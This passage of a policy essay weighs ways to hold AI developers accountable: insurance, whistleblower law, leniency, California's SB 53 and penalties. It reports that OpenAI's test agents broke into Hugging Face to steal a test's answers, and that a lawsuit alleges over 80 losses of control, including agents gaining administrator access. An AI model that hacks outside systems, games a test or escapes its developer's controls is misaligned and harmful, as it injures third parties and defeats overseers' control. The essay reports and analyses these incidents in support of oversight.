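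- On August 27 the California court set aside the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and a designation made under one procurement law. It held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements.
- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted 2–1 to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law from 2018. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Training each new version of Claude, in its view, gave Anthropic enough control to create a risk.

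Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

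Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns. A powerful customer can easily avoid a restriction that only one developer keeps. If Congress banned the same uses, the Pentagon would gain nothing by changing suppliers. A ban would also answer part of the government's complaint, because elected officials rather than a company would have set the limit.

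### When insurance makes companies more careful

An insurer can demand information before it sells a policy. It can charge a careless developer more, exclude certain accidents or refuse to cover the developer at all. But insurance creates *moral hazard*, because a company that doesn't have to pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them.

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. The insurer might make the customer pay part of every loss, adjust the price to each customer's risk, inspect the customer's work, or refuse a claim after gross negligence. Some insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Critics' counterexamples include insurers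 that charged too little to win business and insurers that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1 billion, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the developer an average of $10 million a year, which is more than it costs. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, so it won't buy it. If the insurer checks for the safeguard and takes $10 million off the annual premium, the developer will buy it again, but the discount only restores the incentive it had without insurance.

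Insurance can lead a developer to buy a safeguard even when the developer couldn't pay for the accident. Suppose an accident has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, and a $15 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society $500 million a year on average. But a developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would save the developer only $10 million, which is less than it costs. Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $2 billion of insurance, which is only 4% of the possible damage. If the insurer prices the risk correctly, the safeguard lowers the premium by $20 million, so the developer buys it.

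### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers normally rely on having many customers whose accidents are independent. If an insurer covers 10,000 drivers who each have a 1% chance of crashing in a given year, it can expect about 100 crashes. The number will only occasionally be below 80 or above 120, so the insurer knows roughly how much money to keep for claims.

If one insurer covered five AI developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $50 billion accident, a fair annual premium would be $500 million each, or $2.5 billion in total. In about 95 years out of 100, the insurer would pay nothing. In the others, it would owe at least $50 billion, which is 20 years of premiums. An insurer that expects such an accident to bankrupt it has little more reason to worry about one than the developer does.

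Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure either. A developer with a 1% annual risk has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, so a decade without one would barely help the insurer set a price. The technology would also have changed several times by then. And money can't repair some catastrophes, however large the policy.

Insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, but Trout thinks insurance could do the most good there, because customers already push developers to prevent everyday faults. He doesn't expect insurers to cover these risks without legislation, and he thinks a badly designed law could waste the opportunity. A law that required a little insurance for every kind of accident would mostly cover risks that the market already handles.

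Trout would instead require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together, so that none of them could shop around for the most lenient insurer. He would also ban *pure captives*, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that insures itself through a subsidiary has not passed the risk to anyone else. Shared ownership of an insurer would give each developer a financial reason to care how the others behave, as American reactor owners already have because they share the cost of major accidents.

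The insurer's strongest sanction would be to refuse cover, but that would stop a release only if the law required companies to have cover before releasing a model. The insurer's owners might also be reluctant to give it strict inspectors. The government would still have to set the minimum cover and decide who pays for losses above it. If companies expect the government to rescue them, they and their insurer have less reason to be careful.

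An insurer cares only about harm that its customer would have to pay for. If the courts don't hold a developer responsible when a criminal misuses its model, the insurer has no reason to ask how the developer prevents misuse. Trout finds that insurance works best alongside laws that make a company liable without proof of fault, or that make one company liable for the whole accident. Without clear liability, compulsory insurance would give developers little reason to change anything.

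### What Hugging Face could do as a victim

Outsiders who suffer harm have the clearest reason to complain. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems and said it did not yet know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

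On July 21, OpenAI admitted responsibility for an attack on Hugging Face. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards turned off, and the models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

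Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the incident five days before OpenAI, the developer, did. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed it if Hugging Face hadn't. California's SB 53 did not cover the incident.

As a technology company, Hugging Face was unusually well placed to recognise an AI agent in its own systems. A school or a small clinic might never have found out. Even Hugging Face couldn't say in its first announcement who had caused the harm, and victims can't punish a developer until they identify it. Developers could make identification easier by keeping records of what their test agents do online and checking them whenever another company reports an attack.

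Once it knew, Hugging Face could have gone to court, complained to the authorities or refused to do business with OpenAI. Instead, it chose to work with OpenAI to deal with the breach, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". That was a reasonable response to an accident, but a company that hosts other people's AI models also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

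A lawsuit might not have been much of a deterrent anyway, because compensation depends on the harm that actually happened. Suppose the investigation and repairs cost the victim $5 million. A court would usually award about that much, even if the same failure could have done $5 billion of damage at a power company. An insurer could treat the same incident as a warning and raise the developer's premium, and a regulator could order the developer to stop testing until it had fixed the problem.

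The only penalty Hugging Face imposed was publicity, which cost it almost nothing. The publicity may also have influenced the White House accord ten weeks later, although Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own incidents by then.

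## Whistleblowers and companies that report themselves

Months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors with hindsight, but the two employees seem to have been right that its monitoring was inadequate.

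A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to managers, authorities or the public. Insiders matter a great deal in AI because outsiders can rarely tell that a developer skipped a safety test. Rivals that skip tests themselves keep quiet, like the law-breakers in Acemoglu and Jackson's model. Employees also profit from silence, through their pay and shares, but only one of them needs to speak up. If 30 people know about a skipped test and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 79%. The chance is lower if each of them waits for a colleague to go first.

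### What keeps insiders quiet

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He thought this would cost him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, who campaign for stronger protection. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the dispute. It said it was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements, and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

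In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter asked AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

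In July, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, and five members of Congress wrote to the company, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz published, the lawmakers note that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and ask whether OpenAI followed such policies itself.

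Better contracts solve only part of the problem. An employee who owns shares in a developer loses money if a report delays a valuable model, even if their contract allows the report. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking up.

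### What happens to a report

Suppose an engineer discovers that her employer released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. She needs to know what she may disclose and to whom, whether anyone will act on it, and what happens if the company fires her. The table compares California's SB 53, the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive.

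| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Employees; a later version adds contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders |
| What may they report? | Violations of SB 53, or a danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk | Violations of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to health, safety or national security | Violations of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
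| To whom? | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Managers, regulators, Congress | Managers or authorities, and in some cases the public |
| What if the company retaliates? | A lawsuit, with legal costs if the employee wins | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit | Remedies under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| Is there a reward? | No | No | None required |
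| Is it in force? | Since January 2026 | No | Yes, and for the AI Act since August 2026 |

If the engineer found the missing test while repairing a server, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, because assessing risk isn't her job. California's general whistleblower law would still cover a report that the company had broken a law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 made fewer people eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

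SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The federal bill has no such threshold. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the US government has long protected its own employees under the "substantial and specific" standard, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The engineer's evidence might meet that standard, but a general fear that AI will escape human control might not be specific enough.

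EU law protects people who report violations. Failing to look for a danger can be a violation, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer in San Francisco could send her evidence to EU regulators, but if her employer fired her for it, she probably couldn't rely on European law to get her job back.

Protecting an engineer who reports a dangerous model doesn't oblige anyone to do something about the model. California's attorney general can seek fines for violations of SB 53, but the law doesn't let him withdraw a model because it is dangerous. The federal bill would protect the engineer but wouldn't create a regulator to act on her report. EU authorities normally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done or plan to do.

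If the company fires her, much depends on who has to prove the reason. Under SB 53, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Under the EU directive, she only has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm at work. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

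Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill on May 15, 2025. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists six cosponsors from both parties, but PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows that the bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If neither version passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

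### Who exposes fraud, and what rewards do

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often insiders expose wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds brought to light by someone outside top management, compared with 13% each for journalists and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. No single group caught most of the frauds, and the figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

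Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their jobs.

Paying whistleblowers seems to bring more of them forward. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government, on the government's behalf, and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Insiders in health care can often use this law because government programmes pay for much of American health care. They exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, though other differences between the industries may explain some of the gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

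Congress created a similar reward for securities violations in 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in a case, if the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the year ending that month, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Excluding those two people's tips, that is about one award for every 230 tips, although an award usually comes years after the tip. An AI agency that offered rewards would need staff to sort through many weak claims.

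Large payments show that the SEC found some tips useful, but not that companies behave better. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the federal reward reduced fraud. Some companies already faced similar state laws, so the reward changed less for them. Compared with these companies, the others became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. The estimate relies on indirect signs of fraud, since nobody can observe all of it.

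Under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million, a 30% share of the penalty would be at most $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. If an insider is certain to lose $2 million by reporting, and one report in ten leads to a fine, a 30% share would cover the loss on average only if the fine was at least about $67 million. A legislature that keeps fines low would have to pay whistleblowers from some other fund.

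The securities reward may already apply to some AI cases. Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, and a listed company that falsely tells investors it ran a safety test may be breaking securities law. An employee who reports this could qualify for an SEC award if the falsehood matters to investors and leads to a large enough penalty. The employee's claim is much weaker if the company skips the test and says nothing about it.

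### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around October 1, 2026, two days after signing the White House accord, which promised outside auditors. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep their models' reasoning readable.

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups describing their dismissals. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.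 He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not publish its evidence.

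Later reports said OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI also had reason to worry about leaks because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

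Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from what either side has published whether the dismissals were justified. A developer has to protect its model designs, and it is hard to tell an honest conversation from a leak when the messages disappear. But the researchers can't defend themselves publicly without discussing the material they are accused of mishandling. The dismissals may therefore discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI's reasons were sound.

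The dispute also exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 protects reports to managers and public authorities, and METR is neither. The federal bill has a similar gap. Outside auditors depend on frank conversations with staff, so any law that requires audits should also protect employees who speak frankly to the auditor. In the meantime, the audit contract could list what staff may share and let the auditor object if the company disciplines someone for sharing it.

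On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to their letter, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight existed. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by November 13 but could not compel OpenAI to respond.

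*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers who know these models told Mills they fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

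OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, a rule that applies only at release misses some of the danger, and employees may be the only people who could report it.

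The sources spoke anonymously, so readers can't check who they are or how many colleagues disagree. Talking to a reporter is safer than signing a complaint if nobody identifies the source, but it gives a regulator much less usable information. An attorney general who wanted to investigate would need a document, a date or a witness.

### Confessing first

Companies can also report themselves, and competition authorities have had some success in persuading members of *cartels* (groups of companies that secretly agree on prices) to do so. Every member profits from silence, and customers rarely know the agreement exists. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically promised not to prosecute the first member that confesses before an investigation begins and meets its conditions. Employees who confess with the company get the same promise. The other members face fines, and their managers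 may go to prison.

The offer works by making members distrust each other. Suppose staying silent earns a member another $30 million if the authority never learns of the cartel but costs it $270 million if the authority does. Silence is profitable as long as the chance of the authority finding out is below 10%. If the authority has a 5% chance of discovering the cartel by itself, a member should confess once it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that another member will confess first. Without the offer, members have no reason to confess, so none of them needs to worry that another will.

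Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated the effect of leniency from two decades of American cartel cases. Nobody knows how many cartels go undiscovered, so he used the timing of discoveries. If leniency exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump when the policy begins and later fall below their old level, which is what happened. His model implies that the policy raised the rate of detection by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and other changes in the 1990s could have contributed to the pattern.

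A skipped safety test usually differs from a cartel in having only one company behind it. No rival took part, so no rival can confess first. Leniency between developers would suit a secret agreement to use weak tests or to hide a shared accident. For most violations, the company would instead have to fear its own employees, contractors and auditors. A leniency scheme for AI developers would therefore need

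- a penalty large enough to be worth escaping, which SB 53's fine is not;
- protection for insiders who report first, including those who took part in the violation;
- a fixed promise to the first to report, so that a company doesn't have to guess what a prosecutor will decide;
- an agreement between state and federal authorities, because a promise from one does not bind the other;
- some limit on private lawsuits, which an admission would otherwise invite.

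Victims of a cartel can normally claim three times their losses. Under a law Congress passed in 2004, a member that wins leniency for reporting the cartel and helps the victims with their case owes them only for the harm caused by its own sales. A similar rule for AI could remove the extra damages while still compensating victims in full.

The leniency scheme would also have to exclude companies that planned to confess from the start. Otherwise a developer could skip a test, release the model, win customers and then report itself. Leniency should go only to a company that reports promptly and stops the violation, and the company should still have to give up the profit.

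Whistleblowers make self-reporting more attractive. Suppose a developer discovers that its test agents have broken into another company's computers. If the incident becomes known, publicity and lawsuits will cost the developer $60 million, and it will be fined another $500 million if it hid the incident. If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out, hiding it costs $112 million on average. Reporting it also brings the $60 million in publicity and legal costs, so the developer will report itself only if the fine for doing so is below $52 million. If employees feel safe enough to raise the chance of exposure to 50%, hiding the incident costs $280 million on average, and the developer will report itself if the fine is below $220 million.

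OpenAI's recent record suggests that a company may volunteer little without such a threat. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, lists further incidents that became public after the Hugging Face attack, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. In at least one case, OpenAI said nothing for weeks, until outside investigators found the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

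Aviation has made it easier to report honest mistakes. American pilots can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI developers could similarly report near misses, such as an agent that reached a system it shouldn't have but did no damage. They have less reason to do so than pilots, whose own lives are at risk when something goes wrong.

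Military buyers may get reports sooner than the public does. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes a House proposal to create a Defense Department programme that collects and analyses AI incidents, and to protect people who disclose them. In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) reports that a Senate bill would go further by creating new reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

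### When no authority wants to act

A report achieves little if nobody acts on it, as Harry Markopolos found when he warned the SEC about Madoff. Khan and Roy would expect the same to happen if an AI whistleblower's evidence reached only officials with a stake in the developer's success.

Casar's efforts in Congress support their view. In August 2026 he sent OpenAI 23 questions about its security incidents. Casar (2026) called the company's reply "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs he had asked for. House Democrats also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). The letters had little force beyond publicity, though a House majority could back the same questions with subpoenas.

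Some insiders have had an effect even when no authority was already willing to act. Press coverage was enough to make OpenAI give way to Kokotajlo. In September 2026 another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public letter warning that AI could escape human control. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, backed him within hours, and two more Anthropic researchers echoed the concern. The outlet thinks Congress, which had ignored earlier warnings, paid attention this time because Coxon's colleagues supported him. It reports that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune then sponsored a bill to let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk.

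New York's city council was also considering a package of AI bills, and its speaker asked Coxon to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Coxon's warning was about the whole industry's direction, so it could increase demand for new rules, but it didn't identify a violation that anyone could punish. The engineer's evidence of one missing test could support a case, but it is unlikely to reach 100 million people.

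A whistleblower would do better to choose an authority that already has a reason to care. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. Because the attorneys general have this promise in writing, evidence that directors had put revenue first would interest them, whatever the White House thinks of it. Either could still decline to pursue a company important to their state's economy.

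Enforcement under the False Claims Act depends less on officials. If the government declines to take over a whistleblower's lawsuit, she can continue it herself and keep a larger share of any money recovered. Suppose a federal contract required a developer to run certain safety tests, and to get paid, the developer falsely certified that it had run them. An engineer with proof could sue even if the agency that bought the model preferred to keep using it. The government can still ask the court to dismiss her case, and if the contract never mentioned safety tests, she probably has no case.

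## What laws imposed from above can do

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted to act after OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state's AI safety law gave him few ways to do so. In November 2026, he sued OpenAI under two much older laws.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

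- publish a framework that explains how it decides a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it secures the model's weights and how it uses outside assessors;
- follow that framework;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
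- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about any of this, unless they were reasonable and in good faith.

Each violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The law sets no safety standard that a model must meet, requires no outside audit, and gives no one the power to stop a release. The state holds each developer to a framework that the developer writes itself, so a vague framework is legally safer for the developer than a precise one.

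Earlier drafts of California's AI safety law were stricter. An August 2025 draft, outlined by Stanford Law School (2025), had a section on independent audits. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million, limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept assessments of internal models from the public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

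Some defenders of SB 53 judge it by the information it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks so that later laws can be better. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, the fine only has to be large enough to make companies publish and report. But the state also has to be able to check what they tell it.

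### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came in February. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI does not appear to have been fined.

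Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the attack fell far short of that.

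The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This provision comes closest to what happened, but it leaves a lot of room for argument. A state that waits for injuries will not hear about many near misses, which are the least harmful incidents to learn from.

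Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, that would be $100 million.

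California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). He sued the company on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

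The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has published technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, even the government of the most populous American state has had trouble verifying what an AI company says.

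By then OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed SB 53 in the legislature, proposed on August 21 that the law also cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A reluctant violator would make this kind of request, because the new duties would bind its rivals too.

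But OpenAI asked only after the attack had become public. It also defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Bonta's complaint describes agents that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. That might not count under that definition, although the company also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

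Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) in California's legislature on December 7, with the support of two advocacy groups. SB 53 mostly lacks the standards and enforcement named in the bill's title.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that, like California's, require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it gave large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. As in California, the attorney general brings the lawsuits. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it has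 no enforcement record yet.

Several states with similar laws are harder for a developer to win over than one. If each of three states had an independent 30% chance of acting on a violation, the chance that at least one acted would be about 66%. Fifteen states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

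The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model under these powers. Four months is too short to judge, because EU cases are slow, and the Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it under a different law.

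### How much a violation should cost

SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that can receive it. That company takes in about $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day.

The gain from breaking the rule can be far larger than the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model earns $10 million a day in profit and that skipping an assessment lets the developer release it 30 days early. The developer gains $300 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, Bonta would have to prove 300 separate violations to cancel that gain, or 30 under the original cap of $10 million per violation.

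A small fine per violation can add up to a large penalty if a court counts many violations. Bonta is seeking only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count how many times a company repeated a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a misleading claim about its safety could reach many people.

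Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from its risky practices. That penalty grows with the gain, so nobody has to guess the right amount in advance. But if a developer has an even chance of escaping detection and loses only its profit when caught, it still profits on average.

Suspending the model would hurt the developer more than a fine. In the example above, a 60-day suspension would cost it $600 million, enough to deter it if the chance of being caught and suspended is above 50%. Suspension also gives rivals a reason to report violations, because customers who can't use the suspended model will look for another one, whereas the money from a fine goes to the state. A rival that has run its own tests might hand over evidence that the developer skipped one.

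An official finding could also drive away a developer's customers, because it reaches all of them at once and can trigger the contract terms that let them leave.

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, while the executive who decided to skip a safety test may keep a bonus for the early release. The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a lawsuit over ChatGPT's harm to users. The suit also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

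Companies often insure their executives or pay their legal costs, which weakens the effect of personal liability, but they can't insure them against prison. Since 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Legislators could require the same for safety reports. Prosecutors would then only have to show that an executive knowingly signed a false report, which is easier than showing that a release was reckless.

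### Responsive regulation

Regulators are often reluctant to use severe penalties. Developers know that a court or a governor may not let a regulator suspend a major AI model over a late report.

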